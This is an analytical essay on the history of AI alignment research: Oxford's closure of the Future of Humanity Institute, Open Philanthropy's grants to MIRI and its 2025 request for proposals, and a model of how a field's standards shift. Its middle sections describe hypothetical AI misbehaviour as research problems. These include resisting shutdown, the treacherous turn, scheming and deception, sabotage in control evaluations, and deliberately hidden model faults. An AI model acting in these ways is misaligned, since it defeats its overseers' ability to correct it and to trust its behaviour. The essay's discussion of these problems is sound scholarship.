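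Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills. Its funding grew after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what Martin's school at Oxford had given FHI between 2006 and 2012, and was then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about forty staff.

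### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty barred FHI from hiring and fundraising. It sometimes relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but FHI could no longer replace the people it lost. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and to the freeze that followed. FHI's AI governance team, its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

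To solve the institute's problems, senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They could also have left Oxford, as GovAI had, but they valued the association with the university. Bostrom later regretted staying, and told Ough in the 2024 article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

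In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### What Oxford said, and what others suspected

The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators joked about a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

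Sandberg also blames FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, seriously misjudging how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. The journalist Ough (2025), who gives the fullest outside account in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, also faults both sides. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, thought that being uncooperative had constantly done FHI serious harm. The individual offenses were small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system, traveling without filling in risk assessments, and once leaving the Faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card.

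Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, also said that the Faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then FHI was larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Attempts to improve matters sometimes made them worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's program for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticized his management. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

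An Oxford spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and that FHI had made an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). The university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". Oxford gave no reason in either statement. The only reason on record comes secondhand from Bostrom, who says Oxford told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

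Many people suspected that the controversy over an old email of Bostrom's was another cause. In 1996, when he was 23, he claimed on a transhumanist mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear that claim. In January 2023 he heard that Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of his, was likely to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology. He repudiated the email but said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres, who called FHI's work "eugenics on steroids", took it as further evidence for that view. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

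The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person consulted before the scandal for a review of FHI's position at Oxford wrote that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The email may still have made FHI harder to rescue, though Bostrom says that when he asked Oxford, the university told him it had not influenced the decision to close the institute. It is also unclear whether the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 contributed to the closure. The collapse embarrassed FHI because he had been a prominent backer of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

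The freeze, the refusal to renew contracts and the long quarrel over administration are documented, but the Faculty's motives remain unclear. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty had sabotaged the transfer to Physics, and others spoke of jealousy or a personal grudge, but none of them produced conclusive evidence. The chair of the Faculty, whose arrival in 2018 several staff associated with worsening relations, declined to comment. The Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed too, worked on similar questions in the same Faculty and outlived FHI. This suggests that the subject alone does not explain Oxford's objections. Ough describes that institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to recognize as philosophy.

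Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, thought a good part of its research was poor, and that treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks hid the institutions that produce all three. One commenter on the forum sympathized with Oxford, saying FHI had blurred the line between inquiry and activism and citing a proposal for a British biosecurity institute. Another replied that academics publish policy proposals all the time. None of these objections was about what would count as solving alignment.

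### The control problem

AI became central to FHI's research almost by accident. In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. It is mainly about the control problem, or how people could keep a machine much smarter than themselves from acting against their interests.

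Two claims that FHI helped formalize make this problem hard. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a machine the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Sandberg concludes that dangerous behavior is likely to be common unless somebody designs a system to avoid it.

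The possibility of a treacherous turn puts the burden of proof on the builders, because it makes a weak machine's good behavior poor evidence about a strong one. The argument supports a demanding criterion, that people's grounds for trusting a machine must still hold when it is more powerful than they are. But it leaves open what those grounds should be. MIRI wanted a formal understanding of the system, while someone who accepted all of Bostrom's premises could instead look for a reliable way to contain it.

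FHI's technical work explored several kinds of answer. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and later worked with outside groups, including MIRI on the shutdown problem. Each approach implies a different test of success:

| Approach studied at FHI | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Isolating an "oracle" that only answers questions | The system cannot escape or do harm through its answers |
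| Utility indifference and corrigibility | The system has no motive to resist or provoke its own shutdown |
| Learning values from human behavior | The system works out correctly what people want |
| Human intervention during training | A person blocks disastrous actions before they happen |
| A benchmark of truthfulness | A model gives true answers to test questions |

The second approach requires a claim about motives that should hold however capable the system becomes, while the last requires only a measured result from an existing model. A model could score perfectly on a truthfulness benchmark and still have the motive to deceive that Armstrong and his MIRI co-authors wanted to rule out, because the benchmark measures only its answers, not its reasons for giving them.

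Owain Evans, an alignment researcher at FHI, produced the truthfulness benchmark with two research scholars, and major developers still use it. Ough writes that FHI's researchers were among the first to do empirical as well as theoretical work on alignment. FHI started as a theory-first organization and most of its output was theoretical, but the move toward experiments began partly there, well before Oxford intervened.

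### Drexler's challenge to the single agent

In 2019 FHI also published Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which directly challenged the assumptions behind much of the older theory. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had joined FHI in 2011. He criticized the habit of picturing advanced AI as an agent with its own goals, and argued that people have little need for such an agent in many situations. They could instead get the benefits of superintelligence, and avoid some of the risks, by using a large collection of AI services that each do a particular kind of work. He also thought this was closer to what engineers and companies would want to build.

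In the shutdown problem, an agent resists shutdown because its goal extends past the moment when somebody presses the shutdown button. A translation service that finishes a document and stops has no such goal, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is indifferent to shutdown. Its users would do better to ask whether the translation is right and what other people might do with it. An economy of such services could still be dangerous, particularly if somebody linked them together carelessly. But its safety would depend on each service and the connections between them, and a proof about one agent's utility function would not address most of that.

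Drexler argues that people often don't need to build a goal-directed agent, not that nobody will build one. If somebody does, the old, demanding criteria apply to it in full. His objection therefore limits how widely those criteria apply without disputing the criteria themselves.

The best-known image from Bostrom's work is the "paperclip maximizer", a single AI that converts the Earth into paperclip factories because someone told it to improve production. Seth Baum, of a think tank that studies global catastrophic risks, told Ough that this style of forecast now looks outmoded, since AI seems to be developing toward many systems instead of one that takes over the world. He thought it harsh to call the forecast a mistake, because Bostrom made it before meaningful AI existed, and said the technology might still change in a way that makes it look correct again.

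These are arguments about what AI will be like, and Drexler published his when FHI was near its peak. If they persuaded people to care less about criteria written for a single agent, job losses did not cause that change. Bostrom, however, told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking since *Superintelligence*.

### Where the researchers went

Some of FHI's most influential alignment researchers left long before it closed. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs and now underlies every major language model. By 2018, two years before the freeze, Leike was at the AI company DeepMind, where he was the lead author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The paper defines alignment as agents behaving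 as their users intend, which is one of the field's plainest statements of a behavioral criterion. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

The freeze caused a second and larger wave of departures. Sandberg says FHI lost its lead researchers and, above all, a promising group of junior ones. A forum user, barkbellowroar, wrote before the closure that most of the staff had left, many of them with GovAI. GovAI studies how societies should manage AI, which is separate from the criteria for a technical solution. Armstrong co-founded a start-up and became its chief mathematician. The start-up is trying to develop fundamentally safe AI, an aim close to the older criteria.

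Drexler, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord stayed until the institute closed. Drexler still works on AI strategy and governance. Sandberg joined a new institute for long-term futures research in Stockholm. Ord worked on AI governance elsewhere at Oxford University before joining Forethought, a nonprofit in the city that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Bostrom, who was writing in the Alps when the institute closed, described the closure as a relief.

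Neither Sandberg nor Ough dates most of the departures, so the exact amount of alignment research remaining in April 2024 is unknown, but it was clearly much less than FHI had done before. If losing FHI affected the field's criteria, most of the effect should have begun around 2020 or 2021, when its young researchers dispersed and it could no longer train replacements.

### Topics and the standards applied to them

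In its closing statement, FHI took a cheerful view of its legacy, saying that topics that once struggled to survive "at the margins of a single philosophy department" are now studied in leading AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized research centers. This is broadly true. Dozens of FHI's alumni work in such places, and GovAI is among the leading institutions in its field. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy, with the promise of "big-picture thinking".

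But the claim is about topics. A laboratory can employ a hundred people to work on deception in AI, a question FHI helped to raise, and count the problem solved when its models deceive people rarely enough in tests. That would still fall short of what Armstrong and his co-authors asked for. Sandberg is more careful than the closing statement. He writes that FHI was very successful at producing successors, although many are unlike it or "have different goals".

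FHI also intended to hand its topics over to others. According to Sandberg, it usually found a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted good people to it and then moved on. It had done this with the ethics of human enhancement around 2010. In its last years it was starting work on the moral status of digital minds and the physical limits of advanced civilizations. Even if Oxford had left it alone, FHI might therefore have let other organizations decide what counted as a solution to alignment.

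The strongest argument that the closure mattered is that FHI was based at a university. In the 2010s its members published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was a real science, and Sandberg credits them with helping to make the field credible. With millions of pounds and no product to sell, FHI could have kept questioning whether the laboratories' tests were good enough, but a hiring freeze prevented it from recruiting people to do that in the years when language models became commercially important. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that FHI would have hired people with demanding criteria for solving alignment, when several of its best-known alignment researchers had already turned to experiments.

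FHI's history supports the claim that an institution can close without anyone refuting its ideas. It is a further claim that the closure lowered the standard for alignment, and Sandberg's report, Ough's accounts and Oxford's statements do not support it, because none of them connects the closure with any change in what the field counts as success. Anyone making that claim would also have to account for the different standards that FHI's own researchers had been working to for years.

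## How grantmakers came to favor empirical work

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was MIRI's largest institutional donor, and its grants let FHI grow after 2017. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations go back to 2016, when MIRI and FHI were both growing, so the decline of those groups cannot have caused them. Yet its annual support for MIRI kept rising for the next four years. By 2025 it was openly steering applicants toward experiments on existing models, though it still thought safe superintelligence would require better theory.

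### The 2016 assessment

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and wanted to grow. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, because MIRI was outside academia and its questions often fell between established subfields. Open Philanthropy arranged a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth dealt with how far a program can trust reasoning like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what one more hire would add.

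The funder had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI asked to keep its newest result, logical induction, confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey, a program officer who had previously worked on AI safety at FHI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The process ended with a day-long meeting.

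The paper that did best was about software that updates itself. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, and each new version must be able to do the same with its successor. Gödel's theorem stops a program from proving that its own logic is sound, but the program can prove a successor safe if the successor's logic assumes slightly less. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built tools for this in HOL, a formal logic that proof-checking software uses. If one assumes that a certain number of extremely large sets exist, a program can approve that many generations of successors.

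The outside reviewer, whose comments appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), knew of no earlier system that could do this to any depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried it on a self-updating program. One of the funder's advisors thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research". This advisor expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so an obstacle for theorem-proving machines would seldom matter. Another advisor shared this doubt but rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety proposals, most of which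 also depend on guesses about how AI will develop.

The other two published papers did worse. One, on "inductive coherence", gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. If the procedure runs for long enough, its probabilities should become reasonable, such as about a one in ten chance that a digit of pi too distant to compute is a 7. A reviewer objected that the running time grows double-exponentially, and that anyone who stopped the procedure early would probably have no way to tell how far its answer was from the final one. One of the funder's advisors extended this objection to safety, arguing that a system could satisfy inductive coherence and still report certainty about something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time.

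The same advisor cited work on Q-learning as a different model of good research. Q-learning is a common way to train a system by trial and reward, but it makes the system consistently too optimistic about its situation. Researchers worked out why, designed a correction called double Q-learning, and found that it improved real systems' performance.

The last paper was about a learner that gets its feedback after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected that considerable effort would fix them. Another thought any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

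Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. Open Philanthropy's advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. Deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI, which makes this the most damaging of their judgments in hindsight. The advisors disagreed about the agenda's value, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

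### Where MIRI and its reviewers disagreed

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI*, accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review of the paper on delays, and said that neither that paper nor the one on inductive coherence was very compelling alone. He was interested in how the two fitted together, since one method respects the logical relations between statements while the other learns from observed patterns. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers never saw.

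MIRI had also predicted a cool reception. Before the reviews, Soares estimated a 60 percent chance that outside reviewers would be indifferent to inductive coherence and only a 20 percent chance that they would like it. MIRI told the funder that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress.

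However, some of Soares's forecasts were wrong, which suggests that the reviews were informative. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, and it got one. He said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one found enough problems in a proof that MIRI had to publish clarifications. The reviewers could evidently distinguish the papers by mathematical quality, though it was less clear that they could judge which mathematics would matter.

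Yudkowsky had objected in advance to judging alignment research by its difficulty. He expected that any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. But Open Philanthropy's review form had outside reviewers assess how hard it would be for somebody else to derive the results. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the paper that impressed them most was probably further from a usable idea than its reception suggested. He may have been right, but he left outsiders with no obvious way to tell whether a simple idea was deep.

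Soares thought both sides expected that, by default, people would build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. In his view, the main disagreement was that he was much more pessimistic than the funder's advisors about aligning such systems without that understanding, and thought it was easier for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI came first. One advisor had written that builders would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of such systems would ultimately be an empirical question. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had rejected empirical evidence of reliability as a sufficient basis for confidence. The advisors therefore doubted MIRI's criterion for confidence as well as its method of meeting it, at a time when MIRI was hiring.

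### More money despite the same doubts

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year. It thought there was a case for any annual sum between nothing and $1.5 million, and chose the amount that would most accurately signal its attitude.

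The funder's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the reviewed papers. MIRI had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years when few others did, and had explained the problem of giving machines the right values early and in detail. MIRI might also bring more technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. But the funder thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that its staff had very little experience with machine learning. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

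The funder also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. Despite this assessment, the funding grew.

| Award | Amount | Average per year | Main reason given for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | Some value in MIRI, despite strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
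| February 2019, increased that November | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million, on top of the 2017 grant | Combined judgments of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | Combined judgments of a committee |

The 2017 increase is the most revealing because it followed a success in pure theory. Open Philanthropy (2017) had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Both the field and at least one of the funder's close advisors considered this researcher outstanding. The funder had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical, but it now had much stronger reason to think that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half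 of MIRI's budget. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field.

One respected reader helped more than double MIRI's annual support. This counts against the idea that the funder had stopped considering theoretical work in 2016. It also shows how much agent foundations depended on someone respected in machine learning vouching for it.

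Open Philanthropy offered no new argument about the research for its next two grants to MIRI. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 for its largest grant to MIRI up to that time. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6,243,750 of that grant. The rest was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders supplied his share.

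The new grant and the money still due from 2019 averaged $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. The 2016 grant had covered about a quarter of MIRI's budget. In the same announcement, MIRI also reported $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had predicted, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work to reduce risks to humanity's future. Open Philanthropy's new award was about 95 percent of the total from the three grantmakers.

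The four general grants total $14.6 million, which is hard to reconcile with a steady withdrawal of support. They are not good evidence of growing faith in agent foundations either, because they paid for MIRI as a whole, and by 2020 its main effort was the private program that it declared a failure ten months after the last grant. The funder's annual support rose almost eightfold over four years, although its published view of the research had improved only modestly. The grant amounts are therefore a poor guide to what the funder believed about the criteria, and the same would apply to any later decrease.

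### The 2025 request for proposals

Early in 2025 the same funder, Open Philanthropy, asked for proposals in technical AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if enough applications were good. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and applicants could begin with a 300-word expression of interest.

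The request lists 21 research areas, with stars on the funder's favorites and daggers on those where it would set a high bar. The funder encouraged applicants considering more than one area to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
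| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Seven of the eight starred areas consist mainly of experiments on language models. In one, control evaluations, a red team acts as AI systems trying to sabotage their developers, and a blue team tries to get useful work out of those systems or detect the sabotage. In another, researchers deliberately build models with hidden faults and test whether the standard safety methods can find or remove them. Both kinds of project produce numbers that other teams can try to reproduce or improve.

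The headings marked with daggers are more transparent architectures, conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The second heading includes foundational research on agency. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the accompanying guide, gives as example questions for it how to recognize an agent, which superintelligent minds would keep their goals stable when they reflect on them, and whether an AI's goals are distinct from its beliefs. These questions closely resemble the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. MIRI's second program, which looked for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start, would have fit roughly under the other two headings. A group that wanted to continue either program in 2025 would have had to apply under a heading marked with a dagger.

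It would also have had to meet the funder's general condition that projects should study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Researchers studying agency needed a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects, and the funder preferred them to connect their work with experiments wherever possible. The funder acknowledged that the subject was cut off from real systems partly because it concerned powerful AI that did not exist yet.

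### Why the bar was high

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for setting a high bar for conceptual work. Although the topic was promising in the abstract, it had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and Open Philanthropy might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

Open Philanthropy gave the same two reasons for transparent architectures, where an applicant has to write code, train a language model and test whether people can understand it better, so the complaint about intellectual appeal was not aimed only at philosophers and mathematicians. For moonshots it reworded the first reason, saying that the area had not made clear progress, especially toward methods that could compete with current language models in the computing they require. Open Philanthropy (2025) also posted a copy of the guide on the Alignment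 Forum and asked readers to comment on its priorities. The opening list in that copy has no dagger next to moonshots, so its preferences about them were perhaps less settled than the other version suggests.

The first reason concerns how much progress a given amount of effort produces. It is mainly an objection to a method, and it can be true even if the questions are important, a possibility that the funder's phrase "promising in the abstract" leaves open. A problem might still need to be solved before anyone can safely build a superintelligence, even if many talented people have worked on it with little result.

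The second reason is that a grantmaker can choose better in a field it knows. Suppose that one proposal in ten is useful in each of two fields, and that in the field it knows, a grantmaker accepts 80 percent of the useful proposals and 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts eight useful ones and nine useless ones, so 47 percent of its grants go to useful work. In the other field, it cannot tell useful proposals from useless ones, so only 10 percent of its grants go to useful work. The grantmaker has a good reason to prefer the first field, although the proposals in both are equally good. This reason would disappear if it hired somebody who could judge the second field, even though the facts about agency would be the same.

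Open Philanthropy said its whole list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew, and that nobody should treat it as a list of the most important research. The daggers are therefore weak evidence that the demanding criteria are mistaken.

In 2016, however, the funder had tried to get the expertise it lacked. It consulted a dozen reviewers, and Dewey spent 100 hours on the agenda, but the funder still called its judgment of the agenda's relevance tentative. Soares conceded that much of the case for MIRI's choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey to others. If capable and sympathetic outsiders cannot learn to recognize good work in a field, the field itself is probably part of the problem. It may lack a shared test of progress, which would hamper its own researchers as well as its funders.

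### The theory that Open Philanthropy did invite

In the same request, Open Philanthropy made a strong case for theory. It observed that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, without relying on direct trial and error, and wanted something comparable for AI. It thought many techniques that might make the first very capable systems safe would probably fail later, because most rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. It expected the remaining obstacles to require basic research rather than straightforward engineering. The research would seek a "more principled theory" of how AI systems behave, so that people could estimate how far to trust an AI as its abilities grew.

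Open Philanthropy's criterion was close to the demanding one set by Soares and Fallenstein, who wanted builders to understand why their confidence in a system was justified. Open Philanthropy wanted a theory that would let people judge how much confidence to have. This was somewhat easier to meet, because reliable predictions that a system's actions will be safe enough would satisfy it, even if nobody understood the system in detail. Good behavior in today's tests would not be enough. In its guide, Open Philanthropy also said that the research then under way was extremely far from certain to be enough for superintelligence, and that some of the assumptions behind it might prove wrong or confused.

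The funder wanted a different kind of theory from MIRI's. One of the eight topics it starred was estimating the probability of rare misbehavior from a model's internal activity. A researcher could study how that activity varies from one input to the next and use the pattern to estimate how often the model would produce a bad output, without running millions of trials. The funder recommended trying such methods first on events common enough to count directly, so that researchers could compare the estimate with the right answer. It called this one of its favorite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

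In the version the guide describes, the method can still miss a situation nobody thought to include, just as testing can. A researcher must first specify the range of inputs formally, and the estimate covers only that range.

Another area, without a star or a dagger, was the theory of inductive biases, which are a training process's tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the same data. Such a theory might explain why neural networks handle unfamiliar situations well or badly, and show how likely training is to produce "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue others later. The funder thought that researchers should answer questions about current models by experiment wherever possible. But it accepted that some questions are about every possible input, which no experiment can test, and that theory might become more necessary as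 AI improved and people had more reason to distrust what it told them. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims.

That last requirement is the main difference from agent foundations, in which MIRI started with an ideal reasoner and hoped to work toward real machines. The funder wanted theorists to start with existing neural networks, or at least to return to them often.

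### Totals and shares

Funding for theory can grow even as its share of a field's funding shrinks. The $40 million on offer in 2025 was nearly three times the total of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI. If a tenth of it had gone to theory, theorists would have received $4 million, close to what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in an average year in 2020 and 2021.

Four of the 21 areas in the request, or just under a fifth, are mainly theoretical or conceptual, and only one of the four has a star. This count doesn't show what share of the money went to theory, because grants vary in size, and one grant of $5 million is worth more than 99 grants of $50,000 combined. The stars and daggers also don't show that share, because they record what the funder hoped to support before it had read the applications. Its effect on theory depends on which proposals it then chose and how much other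 funders gave to the same people.

The marks in the funder's request for proposals probably had some effect on what researchers submitted. A sensible researcher with one idea about agency and another about detecting deception in language models would have submitted the second, because the request showed that it was more likely to get money. The funder would then have seen fewer good proposals on agency than researchers could have written.

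### The case for checkable results

A grantmaker with limited money has good reasons to prefer research it can check. It can choose better proposals, and it can tell when a line of work is failing and stop funding it. MIRI is an example of the risk in funding research that is hard to check. Open Philanthropy was covering well over half of MIRI's expected spending when the private program failed in 2020, and other researchers learned almost nothing from the failure. When a published experiment finds no sign of deception, the next team can at least learn what has already been tried.

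Grantmakers also favored experiments because time seemed short. Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for AI systems that could automate most knowledge work tasks within a few years, and it looked for research that could produce useful safety methods before smarter-than-human AI arrived. Lack of time was also part of why MIRI's leaders had given up on agent foundations, but they turned to campaigning for a halt. Both decisions were compatible with the view that a superintelligence would need a better foundation than good test results.

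The weakness of this case is that grantmakers can check results only on existing models. The funder itself pointed out that an experimental method can improve every year on those models and still fail on a system that recognizes the test or outwits its overseers. It tried to reduce this risk by inviting some theory and by offering to consider planning grants of three or six months, so that people with a moonshot idea could develop it before asking for more money. These grants help people start, but they are a poor substitute for the years of salary that MIRI once paid its theorists.

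In 2016, Open Philanthropy treated its difficulty in judging MIRI's work as a reason to give it some money. If the research was better than it looked, the benefit could be large, and other donors were unlikely to pay for it. In 2025, the same kind of difficulty became a reason to set a high bar. A change in circumstances helps explain the shift. In 2016 the funder was considering a single organization it had talked to for years, in a field with few full-time researchers, where even a modest grant could preserve an unusual point of view. By 2025 it was inviting applications from strangers, and many researchers had moved into safety work that it knew how to assess. Funding theory it could not judge now meant passing up more work that it could, even if the theory was as promising as before.

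## How a standard fades when the people who hold it lose their posts

A field can change its standards without anyone in it changing their mind, if enough new people arrive with a different standard. Newcomers to alignment research learn what counts as a solution from their teachers, and later from the people who hire them, review their work or have a reputation for good judgment. If people who hold a demanding standard lose those positions, fewer newcomers are likely to adopt it. The size of this effect depends on how fast the field is growing.

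### The arithmetic of a growing field

Let p be the share of researchers who hold a demanding criterion at the start of some period, and p′ the share at the end. During the period E people enter the field, and a share e of them hold the criterion. X people leave, and a share x of them hold it. Among those who stay throughout, C is the number who take up the criterion minus the number who give it up. If the field starts with N researchers, it ends with N′ = N + E − X, and the number of holders goes from pN to pN + eE − xX + C. Dividing that by N′ and subtracting p gives

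> p′ − p = [E(e − p) − X(x − p) + C] / N′

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. The first term lowers the share when newcomers are less likely than existing researchers to hold the criterion, and the second lowers it when people who leave are more likely to hold it than those who stay. Changes of mind among those who stay affect only C.

In a hypothetical field of 50 researchers, 20 of them, or 40 percent, hold a demanding criterion. Over several years, 550 people arrive, 3 percent of whom hold it. Ten people leave, including eight who hold the criterion, and four of those who stay give it up.

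| Source of the change | Calculation | Result | Part of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 550 × (0.03 − 0.40) | −203.5 | 96% |
| Leavers | −10 × (0.80 − 0.40) | −4 | 2% |
| Stayers who change their minds | −4 | −4 | 2% |
| Total | | −211.5 | 100% |

The share drops by about 36 percentage points (−211.5 divided by the new total of 590), from 40 percent to about 4, even though the number of holders rises slightly, from 20 to between 24 and 25.

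The arguments against the criterion are strong, since they persuaded a third of the original holders who stayed in the field (four of twelve). These changes of mind account for only about 2 percent of the fall because the field was so small when the holders heard the arguments.

Departures also account for only about 2 percent, which weakens the claim that lost posts caused the change. If nobody had left or changed their mind, the share would still have fallen to 6 percent. In a field with no newcomers, the same departures and changes of mind would have cut the share from 40 percent to 20. In a fast-growing field, lost posts can have a large effect only by changing what newcomers believe. Even if all the holders had kept their posts and views and had taught 10 percent of entrants to agree with them, the final share would have been 12.5 percent, which is three times the actual figure but still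 a small minority.

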